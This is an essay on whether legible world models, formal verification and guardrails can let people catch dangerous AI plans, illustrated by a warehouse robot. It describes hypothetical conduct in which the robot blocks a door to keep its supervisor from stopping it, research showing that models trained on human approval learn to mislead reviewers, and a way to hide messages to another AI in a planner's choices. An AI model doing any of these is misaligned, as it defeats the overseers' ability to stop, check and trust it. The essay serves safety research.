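| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without an estimate of how common risky worlds are. A Bayesian agent with an accurate estimate did just as well. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The tests involved only a few hypotheses and no multi-step planning.

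Infra-Bayesianism also leaves the problem of new concepts largely unsolved. One of the agent's hypotheses must still be true, even if it is vague, and someone has to write the list of hypotheses. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the reward is a known function of the agent's actions and observations. Such an agent avoids ontological crises the same way AIXI does, and de Blanc's objection to reward signals applies to it too.

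### A fixed ontology or a growing one

Partial hypotheses offer a new way to handle the door. Designers made the robot's model false when they cut the link from the door to the supervisor. They could instead give it a true hypothesis that doesn't specify when the supervisor comes in. In the worst case, the supervisor stops the robot halfway through the shift, whatever the robot does. Working normally then guarantees five parcels and blocking the door guarantees four, so the robot leaves the door alone. But it would still park in the doorway, which guarantees six, and it would have no reason to charge its battery for the second half of the shift.

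Now suppose the robot's list also contains the full model, in which a blocked door keeps the supervisor out. This hypothesis is also true, and it guarantees nine parcels if the robot blocks the door. Leaving parking aside, no other plan averages more than 8.5, so an agent whose average regret shrinks to zero has to learn to block the door. The theorem that guarantees the agent's competence therefore also implies that it will learn the strategy the designers wanted to remove. The designers can prevent this only by keeping the full model off the list, and a robot that writes its own hypotheses may add it.

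If designers fix the ontology, the constraint keeps its meaning, but the robot goes on misjudging forklifts and may learn a model that is dangerous to act on. If they let the ontology grow, the robot can learn about forklifts, but it may also learn a second concept of the supervisor, and the constraint would not apply to that concept.

The dilemma is less severe for constraints tied to hardware, such as a stop button that cuts the power, because these don't depend on the robot's concepts. It is also less severe for machines with narrow jobs, such as ACAS X, because their designers can revise the model when it needs a new concept. A general-purpose robot would need new concepts far more often. Its designers could have it propose each new variable and wait for a person to decide how the variable relates to "person", "door" and "supervisor". This would work only if that person could understand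 the new variables. One person could do this for forklifts, but probably not for the millions of nodes Byrnes had in mind.

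## Does a readable world model let people catch dangerous plans?

A person who approves new variables for a robot's model has to understand each one. To catch a dangerous plan, the person also has to work out what the plan would lead to. People use "legible" in at least four senses when describing a model, and a model can be legible in one sense but not the others.

| What people understand | Warehouse example | What they can still miss |
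|---|---|---|
| The parts | Anyone can read the rule "a stopped robot stays where it is" | How the rule combines with thousands of others |
| The whole | An engineer can explain how all the rules work together | A variable that doesn't match the thing it is named after |
| The links to the world | "Person" covers everyone in the building, including workers in bulky jackets | What a particular plan will lead to |
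| The consequences of a plan | The engineer can follow a plan to the point where the parked robot shuts the supervisor out | Anything the model leaves out |

Making the parts of a world model readable is the easiest step, but people may still not understand the plans it produces. Most people who know the rules of chess cannot tell why a strong program's move wins. Labels can also falsely reassure inspectors. If a programmer renamed "person" to "N17" throughout the robot's software, the robot would behave exactly as before, so an inspector cannot tell from the name alone what the variable responds to.

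### Forty years of writing down common sense

Cyc is the largest attempt to write a readable model of the everyday world by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas, and the company Cycorp later took it over. Its staff wrote down what people know but rarely state. For example, half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). Lenat reported that by 1995, about 100 person-years of work had produced about a million such rules, covering roughly 100,000 concepts. By 2023, the project had tens of millions of rules and had taken 2,000 person-years and about $200 million.

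According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), the staff found the rules by reading ordinary sentences and asking what a writer expects readers to know. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know the wet head belongs to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then made each rule as general as they could. For example, a single rule about the biological classification of species replaced on the order of a hundred million statements such as "no moose is a mouse".

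Cyc answers questions by logical deduction. Suppose someone asks whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes that the person isn't smiling and combines this with rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". After about half a dozen steps it reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person is smiling. It can print the whole chain of reasoning in stilted English, including where each fact and rule came from.

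An inspector can check a chain of reasoning line by line, but each line is only usually true, and small chances of error add up over a long chain as they do over a long plan. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and they warn that long chains can go wrong.

Cyc's builders also had to compromise for speed. Their general method of deduction was so slow that they switched it off about ten years before 2023, after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, many of which keep their own copies of the knowledge in faster formats. People read the rules in one logical language, but much of the reasoning uses other formats, so an inspector has to trust that the versions agree.

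Cycorp found paying customers for Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for medical studies. Critics reply that ordinary expert systems and databases can do the same jobs, and that Cyc never competed on public benchmarks. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside the company lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. Wolfram, a sympathetic outsider, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but never managed to use it.

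Lenat and Marcus argue for combining Cyc with a language model to build a trustworthy system. The language model would supply breadth, and Cyc would supply explicit reasoning that people can audit. Each could check the other, since a prediction with no logical argument behind it is suspicious, and so is a deduction that matches nothing people have written.

People can read parts of Cyc and trace its arguments, but nobody could read all of it. At ten seconds a rule, one person working full-time would need about 14 years to read even ten million rules. Cyc also mostly answered questions for people who wanted the answers, so we can't learn from its history whether they would have caught a plan that exploited a gap in the rules.

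### Getting a machine to write the readable model

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, wants a machine to write the world model. The model would be in a symbolic language and have no agent attached, and people could search it for knowledge such as how to make AI safe or enhance human intelligence. Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

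The proposal relies on compression. Suppose a file lists 20 facts about each of 1,000 parcels, or 20,000 entries in all, and 15 of those facts are the same for every parcel, such as that it falls when dropped. Listing the 15 shared facts once, under "parcel", and the other five for each parcel would take only 5,015 entries. Ruthenis expects the shortest complete description of any large body of real-world data to work this way at every level, storing whatever the parts have in common once in a higher-level concept. People seem to understand the world in a similar way. They can keep only a few things in mind at once, but they make sense of a body or an economy by breaking it into parts.

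To keep the description readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people already know, such as Python. If Python proved clumsy for describing the world, the machine could define a better language, but the definition would add to the length. A neural network would be a long definition, because each of its parameters adds to the total. Ruthenis therefore expects a chain of definitions, each simple given the ones before it. A reader could start from any term, trace it back to plain Python, and then work forwards again.

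Earlier researchers who tried to learn symbolic models mostly failed. Ruthenis argues that they failed because symbolic models are hard to search for. Small changes to a symbolic structure rarely lead step by step to a better one, and people who modify such structures to make the search easier end up with something like a neural network. On this view, a learning process can pass through any number of unreadable stages as long as its final output is symbolic.

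Ruthenis divides the task into three subproblems:

- **Learning abstractions.** Given many examples of the same small parts, such as the cells of a body, the machine has to find the higher-level thing they make up. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed.
- **"Truesight".** The machine has to recognise a known thing when it turns up in different data. The light-sensitive cells in an eye, for example, respond to a different object whenever the eye moves. Ruthenis has a concept of a solution but no formal statement of it.
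- **Assembling datasets.** The machine has to sort raw data into comparable examples. Here Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas.

The last of these matters because the other two depend on each other. A machine can't learn what a forklift is until it has gathered examples, and it can't gather them until it can recognise one. Ruthenis hopes to finish the research in three to five years and thinks less than a decade is realistic.

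### Would the shortest model be readable?

A commenter on *Research Agenda* doubted that any language can keep everything written in it readable. Some Python programs are very hard to understand, and shortening a program sometimes makes it harder to follow. Ruthenis replied that part of the hope is that the universe itself is understandable, so describing it won't require such programs.

Cole Wyeth points out in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) that a maximally compressed object looks like random noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. This is a serious problem for a method that looks for the shortest description. A short Python program can unpack a compressed file, so the shortest description of a large model might be a few readable lines followed by millions of characters of gibberish. Ruthenis expects some excessively terse code and thinks practical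 adjustments can deal with it. Those adjustments would have to reward something other than shortness, and nobody has shown which reward would work.

Another objection comes from a theorem by Shane Legg, which Wyeth also discusses. A program that can learn to predict sequences up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Ruthenis answers that complex things can still be easy to navigate, as Wikipedia is, because nobody has to hold all of it in mind. That is a good answer for someone looking up how a drug works, but it helps less with catching a dangerous plan, because the harm may depend on an entry the inspector had no reason to open.

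People may not be able to read their own world models. A commenter noted that experts often can't explain their judgement, such as a scientist's sense of which research is promising. Ruthenis replied that everything a person consciously knows is a readable part of that person's model, and that this includes all of science. The commenter agreed that a model people understood this well would contain a lot of new knowledge, but guessed that requiring readability would set AI back about four generations, so that a readable model made from "GPT-10" would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

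Steven Byrnes, who argued with Holtman about labelled nodes, thinks a good world model needs an agent to build it. One could study wrinkled shirts endlessly, he argues, and only something that wants things has a reason to pursue one question over another. Ruthenis would control which questions get studied by choosing the training data and having the model's users decide what to ask. A researcher in program induction, which studies how machines can learn programs from examples, said the agenda would need a revolution in that field. Researchers there have used neural networks and layered concepts for years, so those ideas alone give Ruthenis no advantage.

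Finally, a model that predicts the world has to predict the people and machines in it. A commenter worried that a simulated agent might realise it was in a simulation and try to influence whoever runs it. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the data and modelling only biology or physics. This might work for designing a medical treatment, but nobody could use a model without people in it to check whether a plan would hurt anyone.

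### Reading the model without reading the plan

In an earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that being able to read an AI's world model perfectly would be enough for safety, even if its plans and values stayed hidden. Designers could find the concept they care about in the model, discard the rest of the AI, and train a new decision-maker to aim at that concept. In the warehouse, they would find whatever represents "the supervisor can stop me" in the robot's model and reward a new robot for keeping it true. They would not need to catch the old planner's dangerous plans because they would have replaced it. But this approach depends on choosing the right concept, and a robot that keeps its supervisor able to stop it might still run over a contractor.

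Ruthenis chose the world model as the target because many parts of an AI use it and need its concepts in a consistent format. Plans may have their own format that is much harder to decode. It is also unclear whether today's language models have a tidy world model. Ruthenis cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model answered questions about the tower accordingly, but it did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. An inspector who finds one entry about a supervisor therefore can't assume it is the only one.

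### Running the plan in simulation

People could run a plan inside the world model and look at the outcome, instead of reading the plan itself. A commenter proposed this in 2026 under a post by Byrnes about ruthless superintelligence. Once people have mapped an AI's world model, they could simulate what its policy would do, perhaps with tempting opportunities to misbehave. If the simulated policy killed far more people than ordinary human behaviour does, they would discard it. The commenter accepted that a brain-like world model would not be easy to understand, but expected it to be easier than a model and a policy tangled together.

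Byrnes asked what procedure people could use to tell whether a plan would kill 200 million people if the world model had 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections. The plan would be a list of a few thousand node numbers. A typical entry in the model might be that node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with a strength of 0.16209. That might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody would know that.

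The model would also keep changing. Byrnes estimates that a person consults and edits their own world model about five times a second, and he expects a human-speed AI to do the same. That is 144,000 edits per machine in an eight-hour day. An inspector who spent one minute on each would need 300 working days to review them. Byrnes adds that a company that paused for these reviews would lose to a competitor running 100,000 such machines at full speed.

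People don't need to understand all 10 million nodes to run a simulation, so the proposal is stronger than Byrnes's example suggests. A program could run the warehouse robot through thousands of simulated shifts and count how often the supervisor gets shut out. The program would need reliable labels for only "supervisor", "door" and a few other things. But an unlabelled model lacks these links to the world, and the agent can form new concepts that the labels don't cover.

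The simulation also has to be accurate in the situations the policy creates, and it has to run long enough. If the robot shuts the supervisor out on one shift in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random shifts has about a 90% chance of missing it. If inspectors can think of the situations where the robot has the most to gain, they can improve their odds by simulating those.

### A readable model as a dictionary

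In a January 2026 revision of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes recommends building the biggest and best open-source, human-legible world model possible, though not as the model in which an AI would plan. Byrnes expects future AIs to build world models of terabytes or more, with concepts that people could understand only after years of study, if at all. A good model of what people already know would help them make sense of the unfamiliar parts.

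Byrnes earlier proposed paying Cycorp to release Cyc for this purpose. *A better open-source human-legible world-model* proposes a tool to match the entries in such a model with variables inside a language model, even if the matches are fuzzy and many-to-many. Cyc-style entries are better for this than English words because each has only one meaning. For example, "Friend" in the ordinary sense and "Friend" in the Quaker sense would be separate entries.

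People could then test each match against other facts in the readable model. Suppose a tool matches the warehouse robot's variable N17 to "person". The readable model includes the facts that people can walk through doorways and usually move out of the way of a slow robot. If the robot's predictions for N17 agree with hundreds of such facts, the match is probably close. If the robot also predicts that some things it labels N17 will stand still for months, the variable may cover coat stands as well. These tests would help establish what symbols refer to in the world, which readable code alone does not do, but they can't help with a concept that has no human counterpart.

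Byrnes rates the project three stars out of five, citing perhaps a 50% chance that future programmers would ignore even an excellent model of this kind or gain little from it compared with a mediocre one. Others have replied that language models can already generate much of the same knowledge, which would make Cyc's hand-written rules less valuable. Byrnes does not object to a machine writing the model if people can rely on its labels.

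### What reviewers notice

All these proposals assume that people who can see how a model works will notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model's predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its full formula or only its output.

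People who saw the formula that used two facts were better at working out what the model would predict. But seeing a formula made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them. Anyone could follow these formulas with a calculator, and a world model contains far more that could distract a reviewer. However, the participants were not trained inspectors, and nobody had asked them to look for danger.

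People may also miss errors in a program because the model that wrote it has learned to please them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a language model's answers were correct, before and after training the model further on human approval. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. On programming problems, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points, although the researchers had not told the model to deceive anyone. A planner that searches for plans its reviewers will approve could also learn to mislead them, and making its plans more readable might only make them more persuasive.

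AI can also help the reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

Even good reviewers would struggle with the number of plans. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots proposes 10,000 plans a day, ten of which would shut the supervisor out. Reviewers who catch nine in ten dangerous plans and wrongly reject one in twenty safe ones would let one dangerous plan through every day and stop about 500 safe plans. At five minutes a plan, the company would need more than a hundred reviewers.

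If people first wrote a safety specification, a program could check every plan instead, and people would have to review only the specification. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. They showed 62 people sets of rules in a formal language for describing behaviour over time, and asked whether the rules would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They leaned towards accepting the rules, so they did better on sound specifications than on flawed ones, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In a warehouse, accepting a flawed specification would be worse than rejecting a sound one, because the program would then approve every dangerous plan that the specification failed to rule out.

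## What do proposals for guaranteed-safe AI ask of the world model?

A program that checks plans against a safety specification also needs a world model, because it has to predict what each plan would do. Dalrymple and colleagues build their proposal for guaranteed-safe AI around such a program, which they call a verifier. Before an AI system may act, the verifier must show that the system's behaviour meets the specification according to the model. People therefore have to trust the model, the specification and the verifier, but not the AI system.

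### What the guarantee covers

The formal version has three parts:

- **World model.** For each state and action, the model m gives a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. The set may contain only one.
- **Safety specification.** This is a function ψ(π, m) that gives a number between 0 and 1 for a policy π in the model m, such as the probability that nothing unacceptable happens.
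- **Verifier.** An algorithm calculates this number or proves a limit on it, and people decide which values they will accept.

Suppose a verifier proves that the warehouse robot has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone during a shift. The proof covers every shift the model allows, but it does not show that tomorrow's shift is one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model cannot be exact, they prefer that it allow more than can really happen.

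Proofs about software depend on a model too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. A proof might assume, for example, that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In some memory chips, attackers can change a cell by reading its neighbours over and over, because of electrical leakage between cells. The proof is valid for its model, but the model doesn't include that leakage.

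Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers by strength, from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing falls in the lower half. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can at least measure how much it has not yet covered. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but people can leave the search to an AI they don't trust, because a few hundred lines of code can check the result. That check doesn't cover whether the world model matches reality, which no short program can verify.

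### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | A robot that learned by trial and error |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next camera image |
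| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models that humans made | A system that should give an engineer's model of the robot a reasonable probability |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A diagram of robots, doors and people in which an expert has checked every link |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | A braking model that allows for everything the laws of motion permit |
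| 5 | None; the guarantee holds in every possible world | A proof that the software never requests a speed above 1 metre per second |

Without a world model, a specification can only describe what the system does, not what happens as a result, so Level 5 is less ideal than it sounds. Even if the robot's software never requests more than 1 metre per second, the robot may still roll down a ramp into somebody.

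Rules about a system's own actions can still be useful. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes tests of language-model agents in narrow jobs. In 20% to 78% of runs without guardrails, the agents broke rules that a program could have enforced. Symbolic guardrails made those violations impossible, with no clear loss of usefulness. However, enforcing a rule such as "nobody gets hurt" requires predicting what the agent's actions will cause.

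Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at "Level 4 or 5", which does not fit their own definitions. Level 5 has no world model, and Level 4 requires a proof from physics, which a hand-written model does not automatically have. Most hand-written models would reach Level 3 at best, and only if experts had audited them.

They think writing a model by hand gives people the best understanding of its assumptions and of where it stops applying. Their examples include epidemic and particle-physics simulators, but they doubt this approach would work for people, economies or ecosystems, which are more complex. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on what human cells contain. A single system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a less rigorous one of the people around it.

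### People who might do anything

A model that predicted people accurately would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could understand it. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, like the one used to build a shield. The model would list what people might do, and the robot's policy would have to be safe for everything on the list.

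Suppose the warehouse model allows people to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and to turn or stop at any time. The robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs one second to stop. In that second, the robot covers at most one metre and a person at most two. If the robot always starts braking while everyone is still more than three metres away, it will stop before anyone can touch it. As long as the sensors work, this guarantee holds whether a person is distracted or deliberately chasing the robot, so nobody has to predict how people will behave.

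But people also run. If the model allows for sprinting at 8 metres per second, the robot has to brake at 9 metres. The guarantee still holds, but the robot would hardly move in a busy warehouse, which makes it useless there.

The problem gets worse if the robot can show messages on a screen and the specification forbids it to cause an injury. If the world model allows people to react to a message in any way, somebody could respond to "aisle 4 is closed" by stepping in front of a forklift, so the verifier would have to reject every message. The designers could exclude such reactions, but then the guarantee would depend on their judgement of how people behave.

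Nora Ammann, who helped write the framework, accepts this limit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She does not think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She considers electrical grids and supply chains more promising. A grid operator needs to know only the range within which a million households' total demand will fall, not what each household will do.

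### A limit on harm without a single model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single world model with a list of theories that the system weighs against the data. Each theory gives a probability that an action will cause harm. The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. An average of the members' estimates could be too low if the right member is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be too low, but relying on it could let a single alarmist block every action.

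Their solution is to give a veto only to theories that are plausible enough. The system ranks the theories by their probability given the data, and keeps theory i if

P(i | data) ≥ α × (the total probability of theory i and all theories ranked above it)

It then takes the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. Suppose the robot plans to drive down an aisle and has three theories about it.

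| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aisle is empty | 0.90 | 0.1% | kept | kept |
| People sometimes use the aisle | 0.08 | 2% | kept | kept |
| Someone is working behind the rack | 0.02 | 60% | dropped | kept |

The average estimate is about 1.5%. The cautious estimate is 2% if α is 0.05 and 60% if α is 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the cautious estimate. This holds even when the agent's own actions affect the data. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. A theory with a probability just above one in 20,000 could then be enough to block the action. When designers list more theories, each usually gets a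 lower prior probability, so the robot becomes more cautious.

If the true theory is not on the list, its prior probability is zero and no α is small enough. The data may then favour a theory that underestimates the danger, as they favoured the "quiet" model of the narrow passage. Bengio and colleagues hope that future work can use partial theories, which would not have to describe everything.

The experiment tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known pattern of ten features, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold, so the arms that pay best are also the most dangerous. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden patterns as equally likely, which guarantees that the true one is among those it considers.

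With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee in this game requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

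Small risks also add up. One guardrail in the experiment used the true theory and rejected any action with more than a 10% chance of an explosion. If each of the 25 actions in a game carried exactly a 10% risk, the guardrail would allow them all, and the machine would explode in 93% of games (1 − 0.9^25).

The method could also help against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the sensors record it. Their predictions match until somebody interferes with the sensors, so data from before then cannot show which theory is right. Cohen's agent in the sealed room faced the same ambiguity over its memory cell. A small enough α very probably keeps both theories on the list, and if the first theory counts tampering as harm, its prediction can block the first attempt to tamper.

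Bengio later proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world through Bayesian inference without pursuing goals or taking actions, and in 2025 founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. It would also check actions proposed by other AI systems. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents theorems showing that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. The paper also raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted system if the filter were equally powerful. One possible answer is that people want AI to act as well as explain, and a system without goals does not act. But the filter would then have to be as capable as the agent and remain free of goals.

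### Can a proof reach the physical world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool showed that bugs in the program would not cause it to fail, but proved nothing about the parachute or the landing site. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

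Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The same reply applies to Dickson's point that nobody can measure the world in enough detail to start a precise simulation. It is a good answer where someone can establish the 50-degree limit, but in an unfamiliar setting, finding a limit that is both true and useful may be the hardest part of the work.

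Dickson also describes advocates as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the UK programme, objects that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This makes the promise more modest, but the probability still comes from the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a backup system that takes over when the two differ. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller specification and a model that assumes less about the road. A critic of Ammann's post called such monitoring a good idea but said it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor can detect some of the cases where it isn't, though possibly too late if the accident is the first event the model predicts wrongly.

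Ammann suggests checking only a short way ahead to leave time for the backup. Before each step, the verifier checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety if the main controller continued for two more steps. If not, the backup takes over at once. Choosing a state from which the backup can always recover is easy for a robot that can stop, but harder for a system that gives advice or trades shares.

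### The virus and the whole human body

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could screen DNA orders and reject sequences that might be dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the biology required "so wildly past the state of the art" that it is hard to describe.

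Ammann answers that a much smaller model would be enough. A virus has to enter a human cell before it can infect anyone. The verifier could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it in. Ammann admits that this test is too hard for current methods and would also block some useful gene therapies.

The smaller model also covers less. Dickson points out that a test for viral entry would not detect a harmful sequence inserted directly into a cell by gene editing. Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's developers, proposes a simpler rule: a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper proves that the machine makes nothing else. That proof needs no model of the human body because the board's list contains the biological knowledge. It strongly protects against an AI that tries to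 print smallpox, but it doesn't help the board decide whether a new medicine is safe.

### Hidden messages and borrowed proofs

A plan can satisfy the specification and still carry a secret message. If a planner may choose any of eight equally good routes, its choice can convey three bits of information, and a month of choices could spell out instructions to another AI. Ammann proposes that the verifier also require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The planner could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have exactly one acceptable solution, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

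Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rivals with little trust in each other could use proofs to check each other's AI systems, much as countries verify nuclear treaties. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Its circuits may differ from the design, and a chatbot user can't see what is running. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework includes sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them, which would help, but Ammann still listed the problem as open in 2026.

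Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs but not soon with models and specifications. The prediction about proofs was right, since AI systems have become far better at finding them since 2024. The prediction about models and specifications is harder to judge. Language models can write world models as code, as they did for video games, but a game model is easy to test because the game can be replayed.

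Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental. Young reports a proof that the problem of a system verifying its own meaning is NP-complete even in simplified forms, so no known method solves every case quickly. Engineers don't have to solve every case, because they can reject any design they cannot verify, though this means rejecting some good ones.

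The critic of Ammann's post also complained that advocates cite narrow, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is needed. Ammann answered that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of settings, and that securing power stations and software would reduce the damage a rogue AI could do. This is a reasonable case for the research, but it does not guarantee that a general-purpose AI that talks to people would be safe.

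### Do reliable dangerous plans imply good models?

Some critics think the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be possible only in a fairly predictable world. So if AI can become that dangerous, they argue, good enough world models can also be built.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports part of this argument, because it shows that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps must have learned an accurate world model. But that model might first exist inside the dangerous AI, in a form nobody can read, and people need a model they can read before they let that AI act.

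The AI also needs less knowledge than the verifier. It can choose a plan whose steps it can predict, watch how each step goes, and adjust, but the verifier has to be right about whichever plan the AI proposes. The verifier can reject any plan whose outcome it cannot predict, though this could leave the AI with very little to do.

The two models may also need different variables. To shut down a power grid, an AI needs to model how the switches respond, but not which patients at home depend on ventilators. A specification that forbids deaths requires a model that includes those patients.

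Finally, an AI can be dangerous without being reliable. If a plan has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and twenty systems try it independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This argument is a fair reply to the claim that chaos makes all long-range planning impossible, but it does not settle whether people can build a model good enough to check every plan.

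Dalrymple and colleagues also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can challenge assumptions they can see. But promising a specific probability of harm requires more accurate assumptions than promising only to reduce the risk.

### What ARIA did with £59 million

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed a version of the framework with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially directed. Innovate UK's 2024 funding notice, *Safeguarded AI*, describes the original aim as combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system for understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents. The notice compares the intended guarantees to those for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

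The programme had three strands. The first would create languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects in this strand, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism. The second would give £18 million to one nonprofit to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. The third would test the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine UK teams had joined the third strand by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

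In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand before choosing a winner and moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than expected, and that a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because many of the capabilities it would have developed were likely to arrive soon "by default". Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

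ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus of the applications. The second round was meant to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. By then, ARIA thought the pace of progress had disproved one of the plan's assumptions, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

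The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026. It explains that the programme changed because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that comes with machine-checked proofs. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

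Formal verification has a record of success in cybersecurity. In an earlier project by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Writing the proofs took a great deal of skilled labour, which AI could now reduce. ARIA opened a call for proposals on 20 May 2026, asking teams to state their threat models and assumptions and to work in eight-week sprints. By November it was funding eight projects with £22 million, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

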